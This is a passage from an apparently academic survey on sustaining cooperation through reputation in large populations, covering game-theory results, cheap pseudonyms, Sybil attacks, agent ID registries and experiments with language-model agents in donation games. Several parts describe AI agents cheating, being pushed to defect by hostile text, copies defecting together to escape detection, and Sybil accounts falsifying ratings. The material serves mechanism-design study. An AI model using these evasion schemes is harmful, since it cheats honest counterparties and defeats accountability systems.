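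Sugaya and Wolitzky report from companion work that when agents see only their own deals, committed defectors reduce the largest population that can cooperate to roughly the logarithm of what it would otherwise be. This loss is hard to avoid, though agents can do better if they can also talk to each other.

Heller and Mohlin study an infinite population of extremely patient agents. Before each deal, an agent sees a few of its partner's past actions towards others, picked at random. A tiny share of the agents follow fixed strategies, at least one of which mixes cooperation and defection unpredictably. Heller and Mohlin ask which equilibria survive as this share shrinks towards zero.

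Committed agents make a partner's past informative, because a partner who has defected often is more likely to defect now. Whether this helps cooperation depends on the gain from defecting against a cooperator (g) and the gain from defecting against a defector (l).

If g is larger than l, reputation works backwards. An agent gains most by cheating partners who seem likely to cooperate, so it has more reason to cheat a partner with a good record than one with a bad record. An agent that always defects then gets at least as much cooperation as anyone else and never has to cooperate in return. Heller and Mohlin prove that universal defection is the only equilibrium in this case, no matter how many past actions agents see. (This assumes that an agent's behaviour depends only on what it sees of its partner. If agents can also take account of the date and their own history, Heller and Mohlin prove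 only that full cooperation is impossible.)

### How cooperation survives when l is larger

If l is larger than g and agents see at least two past actions, cooperation can survive. All ordinary agents cooperate with a partner who shows no defections and defect against one who shows two or more. After seeing exactly one defection, some agents defect and the rest cooperate.

In one variant of the running example, an agent that cooperates with a defector loses 5. If agents in this variant see two past actions and the committed agents defect at random half the time, Heller and Mohlin's equations imply that one ordinary agent in eight is strict and defects after seeing a single defection. The rest defect only after seeing two.

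| Defections visible | Chance that the partner defects now | Gain from defecting on it | Expected loss later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Almost none | 1 | 1.75 |
| 1 | 19% | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 50% | 3 | 1.75 |

The gain from defecting is 1 if the partner cooperates and 5 if the partner defects, so the expected gain rises with the number of defections visible. The later loss is the same in every row. On average, two future partners will see any given defection, and each has a one-in-eight chance of responding by defecting. When one does, the agent gets −5 instead of 2, a loss of 7, so the expected loss is 2 × 1/8 × 7 = 1.75.

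An agent does best to cooperate with a partner who shows no defections and to defect on one who shows two. If the partner shows one, it does equally well either way, so strict and lenient agents can coexist. An agent that always defects shows everyone two defections, so ordinary agents don't cooperate with it.

Some agents, but not all, must be strict, meaning that they punish a single defection. Without strict agents, others could defect occasionally at almost no risk, since a partner would rarely see two defections. If every agent were strict, each defection would lead to two more on average and cooperation would collapse. The share of strict agents returns to a middle level because they earn more than lenient agents when they are too rare and less when they are too common.

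When players can see only one past action, cooperation survives only if g is also less than 1. In the original running example, where g equals l, the gain from defecting would be 1 in every row of the table. Heller and Mohlin find that universal defection is then the only evolutionarily stable outcome.

In another version of the model, agents can exchange messages before each deal, which slightly reduces the sender's payoff. Cooperation is then the only stable outcome if l is larger than g. If g is larger, no outcome is stable, and the population occasionally switches between cooperation and defection.

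### What a record should leave out

A cruder record can restore cooperation in the donation game. It shows agents only whether each of a partner's past deals ended in mutual cooperation. Heller and Mohlin call any other outcome a conflict, as when two traders blame each other and nobody can establish who cheated.

When an agent defects against a cooperator, both agents' records now show a conflict. In the running example, cheating saves an agent 1, and the agent loses 3 each time a future partner defects in response. To deter cheating, a conflict must therefore lead to at least one third of a defection, on average, against each agent whose record shows it. Because two records show it, each defection causes at least two thirds of another on average. The chain of defections dies out as long as this average stays below one.

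Heller and Mohlin prove that cooperation survives when g is less than (l + 1)/2 and fails when it is greater. In the donation game, cooperation therefore survives when b is more than 2c, as it is when b = 3 and c = 1. If b were less than 2c, the punishment needed to sustain cooperation would make each defection cause more than one further defection, and defections would spread through the population. The same threshold applies if agents see both partners' actions in every deal they sample.

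So showing both actions does not allow cooperation in any more games than showing conflicts does. The extra detail can even do harm, by leading agents who respond sensibly to it to punish the wrong conduct. In games with a high g, deterrence requires so many punishments that most of the agents seen defecting on a cooperator are ordinary agents who were punishing someone. Mutual defection is then a worse sign, because it usually involves a committed agent.

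Heller and Mohlin's best design hides an agent's own action whenever its partner defected, so agents can refuse to cooperate with a suspected defector without harming their own records if the suspicion is right. This design supports cooperation in every prisoner's dilemma when at least two past deals are visible. The rule would be easy to apply to a log that reliably recorded both actions.

These theorems also imply that agents cannot always reconstruct good-or-bad labels, like the ones Sugden and Kandori proposed, from their partners' past actions. If they could, cooperation would survive in games where Heller and Mohlin show that it fails. Agents don't need to reconstruct the labels if a registry updates them.

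All these results apply to a population where the share of committed agents is close to zero, so they don't show how many committed agents a population could tolerate.

### When punishment hurts everyone

To sustain cooperation, even a population that recognises its defectors must be able to punish them more severely than everyone else. In *Bad apples in symmetric repeated games*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023) extend their theorem to players who know each other's identities. They call an action "population dominant" if anyone who takes it earns more than the population average, by a margin that grows with the share of players who do something else. If committed players take such an action and their number is uncertain in the same way as before, rational players in a large population almost always take it too, however patient they are and whatever they can observe.

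Always defecting is not population dominant in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma when players can recognise their partners. The other players can defect against a defector while cooperating among themselves, which leaves the defector with a below-average payoff.

Suppose 10,000 of the million agents in the running example are committed defectors, and everyone sees every action and recognises its partner. Rational agents cooperate in the first round, which shows they are not committed defectors, and after that they cooperate only with one another. Compared with a population without committed defectors, a cheat's loss in each later round falls from 2 to about 1.98, and the number of further rounds it must expect in order to be deterred rises from 0.5 to 0.505. If the same agents could not recognise their partners, they could cooperate at most 2% of the time.

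Public goods are harder to protect. In one of Sugaya and Wolitzky's examples, each player either works, which benefits everyone else, or shirks. Players can also send each other money, though one cent of every dollar is lost in the transfer. A player who neither works nor pays still benefits from everyone else's work, and always ends up better off than the average. Voluntary payments for work therefore fail in a large population that probably contains some such players. Compulsory fines can succeed because they can push a shirker's payoff below the average.

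Outside payments can also get agents to work if the agents are sure they will be paid. A single principal with enough money can get all the rational agents to work. But if there are many principals and each might be the kind that never pays, the theorem applies to the principals too. The rational principals almost never pay, so the agents almost never work.

Sugaya and Wolitzky also work out what happens when help spills over to bystanders. Suppose that each act of help in the donation game also gives X to every agent outside the pair. It then raises the total payoff of the population by b − c + (N − 2)X, or an average of

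(b − c + (N − 2)X)/N

per agent. A defector who is a bystander gains X. This is more than the average gain if X is greater than (b − c)/2, which is 1 in the running example. Above that level, other agents' cooperation benefits the defector more than it benefits the average agent, so rational agents in a large population almost always defect. Below it, patient agents who see everything can cooperate despite the committed defectors.

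### When the agents are copies

All of Sugaya and Wolitzky's limits depend on Δ being small, which is natural if players become constant defectors independently. But copies of one AI model might all become defectors together. Sugaya and Wolitzky don't discuss AI models, so what follows is an inference from their formula.

Suppose that a million agents run the same model and are either all rational or all committed defectors. A rational agent then knows that none of the others is committed, so the number of agents that always defect is certain to be zero if it follows its strategy and one if it always defects. These two distributions don't overlap, so Δ is 1. The formula's upper bound on how often rational agents cooperate is then 500%, which doesn't restrict cooperation.

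A lone cheat in this population can't be mistaken for a committed defector, because there are none. This removes one obstacle to cooperation but doesn't guarantee it. For instance, plain contagion could work again if agents expected a suitable number of further rounds and never made mistakes.

Smaller groups of copies can have a similar effect. Sugaya and Wolitzky note in their 2020 paper that Δ is also 1 if everyone knows that the number of committed defectors is even, a case they call "rather artificial". It would be less artificial if a developer deployed agents in identical pairs. They add in the later paper that the theorem typically fails if certain players' types are strongly correlated, because others can then compare a suspect with specific players. For example, if Boris and Chen are copies and only Boris always defects, Boris can't be a committed defector.

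A developer could get around this check by making all its copies defect together. Suppose a hundred developers each run 10,000 copies, and each developer's copies all behave alike, so that the developers are effectively the players. If one of the hundred is expected to be bad, Δ is about 0.37 and the formula sets no limit on cooperation. If ten are expected to be bad, Δ is about 0.13 and the limit is roughly two thirds. If the million agents instead failed independently, they could cooperate at most 2% of the time with 1% expected to be bad, and at most 0.7% of the time with 10%.

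But agents that all run the same model can still behave differently. One instance might defect because of its user's instructions or hostile text it has read. If each instance independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of this, the expected number of committed defectors is 100 again, Δ returns to 0.04, and the limit returns to 20%.

A common cause doesn't remove the limit either if instances still fail independently after it occurs. Suppose a faulty update might raise every instance's failure rate from one in 10,000 to one in 100. In a population of one million, agents would be unsure whether to expect about 100 defectors or 10,000, but one more defector would be hard to notice in either case.

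## New names and many copies, 2001 to 2026

A registry can keep perfect records and still fail to deter cheating, because each record is attached to a name and a cheat may be able to change its name. Anybody can open a new account on many websites within minutes, and the operator of an AI agent can start a new copy even faster. If other agents treat newcomers the same way they treat members in good standing, an agent that takes a new name after each round can cheat every time without being punished.

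Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, describe a woman who told invented stories about herself to an eating-disorder chat group. When the members found her out, she moved on to other support groups with new stories. Friedman and Resnick ask how much cooperation is possible when anyone can do this freely.

### What newcomers have to pay

In their model, players are matched at random, and new players constantly replace those who leave. Everyone can see the history of every name, but nobody can tell a newcomer from an existing player using a new name.

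Ending cooperation for everyone after any defection would deter cheating, but it is as fragile as plain contagion. Friedman and Resnick instead propose that newcomers "pay their dues". A newcomer has to cooperate in its first round, while established players sometimes refuse to cooperate with it. Everyone refuses to cooperate with a player that has broken the rules, so a cheat does best to take a new name and start again as a newcomer.

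Let r be the chance that a veteran refuses a newcomer. An agent that cheats saves c now, and with probability δ it is still there next round under a new name. Its partner is then a veteran with probability δ, and the agent loses b if the veteran refuses it. Otherwise its partner is another newcomer. Had the agent kept its old name, it could sometimes have refused that newcomer and saved c, but now it has to cooperate. Cheating therefore doesn't pay if

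δ × r × (δb + (1 − δ)c) ≥ c.

Friedman and Resnick's own payoffs correspond to b = 2 and c = 1. If b = 3, c = 1 and agents expect fifty more deals, veterans must refuse at least 34% of the newcomers they meet. For agents with very long lives, this minimum approaches c/b, or one third.

Each refusal wastes 2, or an average of about 0.68 per newcomer if agents expect fifty more deals. The total depends on how many newcomers there are, so it rises steeply with turnover. For a million agents:

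| Further rounds an agent expects | Newcomers per round | Share of newcomers that veterans must refuse | Share of the full cooperative payoff lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 200 | 33% | 0.007% |
| 50 | about 20,000 | 34% | 0.7% |
| 9 | 100,000 | 40% | 3.6% |
| 4 | 200,000 | 48% | 7.7% |
| 1 | 500,000 | 100% | 25% |

If agents expect less than one further round, a single round of dues can't deter them even if veterans refuse every newcomer.

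These figures leave out mistakes. An honest agent that defects by accident also has to start again. If agents expect fifty more deals and defect by accident 2% of the time, about as many start again after a mistake as arrive for the first time, which roughly doubles the loss.

Imposing dues on real newcomers seems unfair, but collecting them only after a round in which somebody cheated would rarely spare anyone, because among a million agents somebody slips in nearly every round. One more defection also hardly changes the total. Friedman and Resnick prove for their payoffs that, in a large population with occasional errors, no equilibrium does significantly better than dues. Veterans must on average do enough better than newcomers that they don't gain by cheating and starting again under a new name. The most efficient way to create that gap is for veterans to refuse newcomers, since each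 refusal lowers the newcomer's payoff by 3 and raises the veteran's by 1. If newcomers refused each other instead, the same amount would be wasted but no veteran would gain, so schemes in which newcomers start with low stakes among themselves are less efficient.

People already give newcomers worse terms. Friedman and Resnick mention eBay sellers who waited for a new buyer's cheque to clear before shipping the goods, and playing-card traders who expected the person without a reputation to send first.

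### Fees and deposits

An entry fee can replace the dues. Suppose a new name costs F and newcomers who pay it get full cooperation. A cheat saves c now and pays F for a new name if it is still there next round, so the fee must be at least c/δ to deter cheating. With fifty more deals expected, the minimum fee is 1.02, and an honest agent earns 102 over its life. The fee goes to somebody else, so no value is lost.

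A single fee is hard to set because it has to suit everyone. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, some players, the rich, care about money a hundred times less than others do. Players expect nine more rounds and gain 10 in total by cooperating throughout. Their formula implies that deterring the rich would take a fee of about 111, which would keep the poor away. Short lives cause a similar problem. An agent that expects one more deal can earn 4 in all, and deterring it takes a fee of 2.

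The fee also has to match what an agent can steal, which may grow with its reputation. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that attracts more business as its reputation improves, but can at any time steal part of that business and start again with a poor reputation. In the baseline, the agent earns 6% of the business it handles and could steal 70%, so one theft brings in as much as about twelve rounds of honest work. The paper's formulas imply that, if reputations change slowly, an agent that expects fewer than about eleven more rounds becomes more tempted to steal as its reputation improves.

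Gatta and his co-authors also consider a deposit that the agent forfeits if it cheats. With the same numbers, an agent with the best possible reputation would have to deposit about 59% of the value it handles to make stealing no more profitable in the short run than honest work. This assumes that the agent loses nothing while its money is locked up. Friedman and Resnick note that a deposit, unlike a plain entry fee, requires some authority to decide who has cheated.

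### Names that cannot be replaced

Dues and fees both fall on honest newcomers because nobody can distinguish them from returning cheats. To remedy this, Friedman and Resnick propose a "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier. An intermediary checks each applicant's identity and issues only one identifier per person for a given arena, such as an auction site. People may still join under ordinary names, but everyone refuses to cooperate with anyone who does, so in equilibrium nobody uses ordinary names.

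The community can then trust newcomers immediately, and a mild punishment is enough. If everyone refuses a cheat for one round, the cheat saves 1 by cheating and loses 3 with probability δ. This deters cheating if δ is at least one third, the same threshold as under full observation in the first section.

The intermediary doesn't need to know which identifier belongs to whom. Friedman and Resnick explain the cryptography with an analogy to carbon paper. The applicant writes a new name on a letter, seals it in an envelope with a sheet of carbon paper and signs the outside. The intermediary checks that this person has not applied before and signs the envelope. The carbon paper copies the intermediary's signature onto the letter, which certifies a name the intermediary has never seen.

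Someone must decide how wide an arena should be. In a wider arena, a bad record follows a cheat to more places, but other information about people follows them too. For example, a member of an Alcoholics Anonymous forum may not want other websites to link his posts there to the rest of his life.

All of this depends on each applicant having one real identity that somebody can check. Ford and Strauss suggested checking identities at "pseudonym parties", where each person who attends in person receives one online persona. Allowing one identity per AI instance would achieve nothing, because an operator can create as many instances as it likes. The limit would have to apply to people or companies, and all of a company's agents would then share its reputation.

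### One party with many names

Where names are easy to create, a party can also use many of them at once. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) described this problem in peer-to-peer networks, which guard against faulty or hostile computers by relying on several computers instead of one. This fails if those computers are really one attacker using several names. Douceur showed that without a central authority to certify identities, such attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions, such as everyone having equal resources. A network could require every member to solve a hard puzzle at the same moment, but an attacker with the power of ten ordinary computers could pass as ten members.

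An attacker can use Sybil names to exchange good ratings, record deals that never happened, and corrupt gossip. In an earlier section, agents corrected their mistakes by repeatedly asking three others and adopting the majority opinion. Suppose a million honest agents do this about one player, 5% of them start out wrong, and an attacker adds names that always repeat the false opinion. By a rough calculation, the honest agents still mostly settle on the truth if fewer than one name in nine belongs to the attacker. Above that share, each round of questions spreads the false opinion further. With 250,000 fake names, a fifth of the total, 98% of the honest agents hold the false opinion after eight rounds.

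To hold one name in nine, the attacker would need 125,000 names, which would cost about 127,500 at an entry fee of 1.02. If those names allowed 10,000 of its agents to cheat in every round and keep their good reputations, each of these agents would earn 1 more per round than an honest agent, and the attacker would recover the fees in thirteen rounds. A fee that deters a single agent from cheating and returning under a new name can therefore be far too low to prevent a Sybil attack.

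Random matching gives some protection because an attacker can rarely arrange for its own agents to meet. But in real markets, agents can choose their partners, so an attacker's newcomers could even give their dues to its own veterans.

### Who is punished when the player is an AI agent?

In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose giving each instance an identifier, which could link to a record of past incidents. They define an instance roughly as one chat session, and note that regenerating a response creates a new instance. A record tied only to an instance would therefore be very easy to lose.

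They suggest that an ID could also show incidents involving the same user, the same AI system or earlier versions of that system. If one instance creates others, their IDs could point back to it, so an investigator could trace a campaign by many agents to its source. The ID system would have to stop attackers from attaching somebody else's ID to their own instances and using up that party's good reputation.

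An ID for the model alone cannot show which copy is responsible for an act. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) points out that every copy of a release has the same hash, a fingerprint computed from the model's weights. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) discuss tying an agent to a person or company, much as a licence plate ties a car to its owner. The owner's identity could be visible only to authorised parties. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) proposes that every AI identity should have a named human owner who answers for it.

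| Who has the record | How a cheat can escape it | Who else suffers |
|---|---|---|
| The instance | Its operator starts another copy | Nobody |
| The account | Its operator opens another account | Other agents on the account |
| The operator | It sets up a new company, or finds someone to act for it | The operator's honest agents |
| The model | Its operator switches to another model | Everyone else who uses the model |
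| The developer | Difficult, short of selling under another name | Users of all the developer's models |

Records further down the table are harder to escape but harm more bystanders. It also matters who could have prevented the cheating. If a user told an agent to cheat, punishing the developer is a clumsy way to penalize the user. If a model cheats no matter who runs it, only the developer can fix it.

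### Holding the whole group responsible

*A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Jean Tirole, 1996) models a group in which some members are always honest, some are always dishonest, and the rest cheat when it pays. Outsiders see each member's past only imperfectly, so they also judge a member by what they know of the group.

Collective punishment can deter cheating that partners rarely trace. Suppose an operator runs 10,000 copies, gains 1 from each cheat, and loses 2 for each copy that partners refuse for a round. Partners trace only one cheat in 10,000. If they then refuse only the guilty copy, the operator loses an average of 0.0002 per cheat. If they refuse all 10,000 copies, it loses 20,000, or an average of 2 per cheat, which is more than it gains, so it has a reason to stop.

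This works only on someone who cares about the whole group's losses. If the 10,000 copies run the same model but belong to a hundred operators, an operator with 100 copies bears 1% of the punishment, or 0.02 per cheat. It will keep cheating while the other operators bear the rest. The developer might still respond, because it loses customers when partners refuse its model.

Mistakes also do more harm. If 10,000 copies make a mistake in one deal in a thousand, they make ten mistakes per round. Partners will trace one of these about every thousand rounds and refuse all the copies because of it.

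Tirole found that a group's bad reputation can also last long after the members who caused it have left. Outsiders who can't tell new members from old ones distrust them all, so a new member gains little by being honest and may as well cheat. Among copies of an AI agent, one copy's conduct is good evidence about the others only while they remain alike. A developer can retrain all its copies at once, which no human group can do, but partners would have to believe that the new version really was different.

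### Agent registries in use

In November 2025, an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged it too early to tell whether identity systems for agents would work at scale. One such system has since grown large enough to measure. In *ERC-8004*, De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) drafted a standard for public registries on the Ethereum blockchain where agents from different organisations could look each other up. An identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a description, a reputation registry collects ratings, and a validation registry is meant to hold independent checks of an agent's work.

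Gatta and his co-authors point out that the standard provides a persistent identity only within the protocol. The identity is not necessarily tied to a person or company, so an owner can drop it and register another. An owner can also transfer an identity, which could give a buyer a good record it didn't earn. However, Friedman and Resnick cite work by Steven Tadelis in which players who can privately sell their names when they leave have a reason to cooperate until the end.

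Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and rating on three blockchains from the launch in January 2026 to 13 May. They counted 173,473 registered agents. Most were placeholders, and only about 12,000 had a valid description that listed any service. The validation registry was not yet running on any of the three chains. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) cites a study by Mafrur and Khusumanegara that also found many registrations and little use.

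| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid description and a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left once flagged ones are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

The August 2025 draft had each agent authorise its reviewers in advance. In the version that Xiong and colleagues studied, anyone can rate an agent except its owner and authorised operators, though an owner can get around this with a second wallet. Reviewers don't have to show that they dealt with the agent. On each chain, at least 98.7% of ratings came with no evidence of a payment or a task.

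The registry's built-in summary is a plain average, and a rating can be almost any size. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have brought its average to zero. Even if ratings had to lie between 0 and 100, the median agent would need only one more perfect rating to reach an average of 90. Submitting a rating on Base costs about a quarter of a cent.

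Xiong and colleagues traced which wallet first sent money to each reviewer's wallet, and flagged reviewers with a common source as likely Sybils. A common source suggests common ownership but doesn't prove it, since one business may fund wallets for many unrelated customers. The largest groups also gave the same scores and labels to long lists of agents, which supports the suspicion. Among agents that also had ratings from other reviewers, the flagged reviewers' ratings typically raised scores by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered them by 9 on BNB Smart Chain.

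The study doesn't show that anyone lost money as a result. The median agent on Base had received only 70 cents in payments, so there was little to steal, although 70 cents is still 259 times the cost of a fake rating.

Xiong and colleagues recommend using medians, limiting each reviewer's influence and requiring evidence of a genuine transaction. Evidence of payment would not be enough, because an owner can pay its own agent through a second wallet and lose only the transaction fee. They also recommend limiting influence by owner instead of by wallet, either by grouping wallets with a common source of funds or by having someone attest to the owner's identity. An attacker can defeat the grouping by funding its wallets from separate sources, and attestation brings back the trusted authority that the registry was designed to avoid.

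## Language-model agents in reputation games, 2024 to 2026

A rating deters cheating only if other agents refuse deals because of it. Counting the ratings in blockchain registries can't show whether any agent lost business because of its rating. In an experiment, researchers can observe both what agents learn about each other and how they act on that information. Since 2024, several groups have run such experiments with language models playing donation games and similar dilemmas.

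A language model might refuse to help a cheat because refusing increases its payoff, because its prompt asks it to, or because it learned from human writing, in which people often shun cheats. Its behavior in other settings depends on the reason. An agent that responds to incentives will stop punishing when punishment no longer increases its payoff, while one that imitates people may punish when it shouldn't or fail to punish when it should. The most informative experiments change the incentives and keep almost everything else in the prompt the same.

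### Twelve agents and their successors

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o, all of which newer models have since replaced. Each society had twelve agents running the same model, and every agent started with 10 units. In each of twelve rounds, half the agents were donors. Each donor could give any share of its units to one recipient, who got twice that amount. No two agents met more than once. In the prompt, Vallinder and Hughes instructed agents to maximise their own final holdings but did not tell them how many rounds there would be.

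A donor saw what share the recipient had given away the last time it was a donor, what the agent that received that gift had given before that, and so on, up to three steps back. After twelve rounds, the richer half of the agents survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies, wrote their own and joined them for another game. Each run lasted ten generations, and Vallinder and Hughes did five runs for each model.

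Vallinder and Hughes report final holdings in the thousands for the best Claude societies, in the hundreds for the best Gemini ones and in the tens for GPT-4o. Because holdings compound, these differences are larger than the differences in generosity. If every donor gave away 10% each time, the average agent would finish with about 19 units, compared with about 390 at 50%, about 13,000 at 90% and 30,720 at 100%.

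Even the Claude societies learned to cooperate in only three of five runs. In those three, first-generation agents gave away 50%, 53% and 54% on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the two that failed. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a society needs some minimum of initial generosity to avoid sliding into defection.

If there is such a threshold, outcomes would be more predictable in a larger population. Averages over twelve agents vary by several percentage points from run to run, but averages over 12,000 independent agents would vary by only about a tenth of a point, so nearly every run would end the same way. The five small runs can't show whether large runs would succeed or fail, because their overall average, 49.6%, falls between the highest average among the failed runs and the lowest among the successful ones.

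Some of the agents' strategies were elaborate. One Claude agent in the tenth generation started by giving 62%. It then gave a weighted average of the three donations it could see, plus 19 percentage points, but cut its gift sharply if the recipient had last given less than 24%. Vallinder and Hughes take strategies like this as a sign that the societies of Claude agents had learned to use second-order information to punish free riders.

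This strategy uses second-order information, but unlike standing, it doesn't excuse justified refusals. If Boris gave nothing to Amara because she had given nothing herself, the Claude agent would give Boris 25%, the same as if he had refused a generous recipient. If Boris had given Amara a normal amount, her stinginess would have counted slightly against him.

When donors saw only the recipient's last donation instead of a longer history, cooperation grew less in the Claude societies and not at all in the Gemini ones. Vallinder and Hughes note that the longer history may have helped simply by showing donors how generous the population was overall.

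In another version, donors could spend some of their own units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. Gemini agents did so in 14% of encounters and ended up much poorer. Claude agents did so in only 0.06% of encounters, a handful across all five runs, yet their societies finished richer than they did without the option. The threat alone may explain the gain, but the results varied so much between runs that it may also have been luck.

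Incentives influenced these societies, because the agents that earned more passed on their strategies. But the new agents also copied text that served no purpose. The Claude strategy above, for example, included a rule for the last 14% of rounds, although no agent could tell when those rounds had begun.

Cost would not prevent a larger test. A run with Claude cost $10.21, so the same experiment with 10,000 agents would cost around $8,500.

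### Agents that choose their partners

In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (multi-agent systems), Ren, Fu and colleagues (2026) let agents decide whom to deal with. Their system, RepuNet, had 20 agents running GPT-4o mini, some described in their prompts as caring about the common good and others as self-interested. After each encounter, an agent wrote a short description of its partner's reputation, scored it from −1 to 1, and decided whether to stay connected to the partner. It could also gossip about the partner to others.

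The agents played a prisoner's dilemma, decided whether to join a voluntary energy-saving programme, and made investments that a partner could misuse. Ren and colleagues also tested the system with parts removed. The table shows the cooperation rate in the last five rounds, averaged over five runs.

| What agents could use | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputations and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
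| Reputations from their own encounters only | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip, without forming reputations | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Gossip added only 2 to 4 percentage points once agents kept track of their own encounters. Most enforcement therefore came from individual agents dropping partners that had treated them badly, much as Camera and Casari's students mainly punished those who had cheated them. About 90% of the gossip in the energy-saving game was positive, so it did little to warn agents about defectors.

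In the prisoner's dilemma that Ren and colleagues used, g is 1 and l is 0.5. Heller and Mohlin showed that records of past actions cannot sustain cooperation in such a game if agents meet at random. RepuNet's agents could avoid this problem by leaving a bad partner, which reduced their payoff much less than staying and being exploited.

A million agents could probably do the same by forming many small circles of trusted partners, but an agent would still have little protection when it had to deal with a stranger. RepuNet's gossip doesn't help here, since a listener can use it to drop a partner but not to connect with an agent it has never met. The experiment also can't show that selfish agents would behave this way, because the prompts told some agents to put the common good first.

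### Gossip about strangers

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that language-model agents punish cheats on behalf of others. In its system, ALIGN, no two agents meet twice, so an agent that refuses to help a cheat must be acting on what others have reported.

Nine agents played a donation game with b = 5 and c = 1. One pair met in each of 36 rounds, so every pair met once, and each agent was donor four times and recipient four times. After each round, the recipient posted a message about the donor in a permanent public log, choosing a praising, neutral, mocking, complaining or critical tone. The prompts described every agent as self-interested, far-sighted and rational. They contained no instructions to cooperate or to punish anyone, but they did mention that the messages might affect how others treated the donor later.

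Zhu and colleagues gave the log to only some agents. In some prompts they told agents that the game would go on forever, with a discount factor of 0.99, and in others that it would end after 36 rounds. It always ended after 36. Selfish donors have no reason to help if they know when the game will end. The table shows how often donors helped.

| Model | "Endless" game, no gossip | "Endless" game with gossip | Known end, with gossip |
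|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning on | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning off | 0% | 94% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 2% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0% | 73% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0% | 69% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 0% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 54% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% | 96% |

Six of the eight models cooperated when the prompt gave them a selfish reason to, and almost never otherwise. Imitation of human behaviour doesn't easily explain this, because people often give even when a game has a known end, as Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels's donors did. GPT-4o mini behaved more like those donors, helping almost every time when there was gossip, whether or not the game had a known end.

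Zhu and colleagues conclude that stronger reasoning makes models cooperate when it pays, and that chat models tend to cooperate too much. Their results support the first claim better than the second. GPT-4o mini and LLaMA 4 Maverick fit the claim about chat models, but Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning off never cooperated when the end of the game was known. Turning on DeepSeek's reasoning raised its cooperation in the endless game only from 94% to 100%. The differences between the reasoning and chat groups may therefore be due more to which models are in each group than to reasoning.

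The models were also responding to a description of incentives rather than to experience of them. An agent that read "endless" faced the same sequence of deals as one that read "36 rounds". Some models had presumably learned the relevant game theory from text. In one explanation that Zhu and colleagues print, DeepSeek's reasoning model compares the 1 it would save by refusing with the later gifts of 5 it would lose, and concludes that cooperating is a "subgame perfect equilibrium". In such an equilibrium, no agent could gain by changing its strategy at any point in the game, whatever had happened before.

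### What the proofs assume

Zhu and colleagues also prove four propositions about selfish agents in their game:

- If the game has a known end, agents always defect.
- If it is endless but only the two partners see each deal, agents always defect.
- If everyone sees every deal, cooperation is an equilibrium when the discount factor is at least c/b.
- If recipients report each deal publicly, the same condition is enough.

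With b = 3 and c = 1, the threshold is one third, as it was under full observation in the first section.

The second proposition seems to contradict Kandori and Ellison, who showed that agents can cooperate even if they see only their own deals. The proof assumes that agents respond only to public information. It therefore leaves out contagion. (A finite population also can't play forever without any pair meeting twice, since nine agents run out of new partners after 36 deals.)

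The proof of the fourth proposition has a gap familiar from image scoring. The proof uses a strategy in which donors refuse anyone who has ever been reported for refusing. Suppose Boris refuses Amara, a known cheat, and she truthfully reports it. Everyone will then refuse Boris for the rest of the game. He would do better to help her, so the strategy isn't an equilibrium once there is a cheat in the population. The result still holds if agents ignore complaints from known cheats, as they would under the standing rule.

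The fourth proposition also relies on recipients to report honestly. A report affects only the donor, whom the recipient will never meet again, so the recipient gains nothing from either lying or telling the truth. If writing a report took any effort, a selfish agent would not write one.

### Cheats and liars in the log

To test whether gossip leads to punishment, Zhu and colleagues added an agent that always defected and never posted messages. Other agents helped it less and less as reports about it accumulated. The researchers also added a pair of attackers that always defected, praised each other and spread false complaints about all the other agents. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than the attackers.

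Ordinary agents detected the lies partly by comparing the reports with their own experience. This is much easier among nine agents than among a million, because in a small group an agent soon deals with most of the others, including those who write the reports. An agent that expects fifty more deals in a population of a million will meet only one in 20,000 of the others, so it can hardly ever check a report, or the reporter's honesty, against its own experience. An attacker could also use far more than two accounts.

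Even with a million agents, the log would be manageable if agents could search it by name. With nine agents, the whole log contains at most 36 messages of up to 150 words each. If a million agents each posted one message per round, the log would grow by up to 150 million words every round, but an agent could look up just the reports on its next partner. For a partner that had been a donor 25 times, those reports would total less than 4,000 words. Checking whether the partner's refusals were justified would be harder, because the evidence is in the reports on other agents.

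Zhu and colleagues also tried replacing the messages with a single digit, 0 or 1. Cooperation dropped sharply when the agents had no agreed meaning for the digits. Even when the prompt explained that 1 was positive and 0 was negative, several models still did worse than with full messages. They conclude that words carry information about norms that a simple label leaves out. But the theory requires only a one-bit label if whoever assigns it follows a good rule. A digit that only reports approval isn't such a label.

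### Different models in the same population

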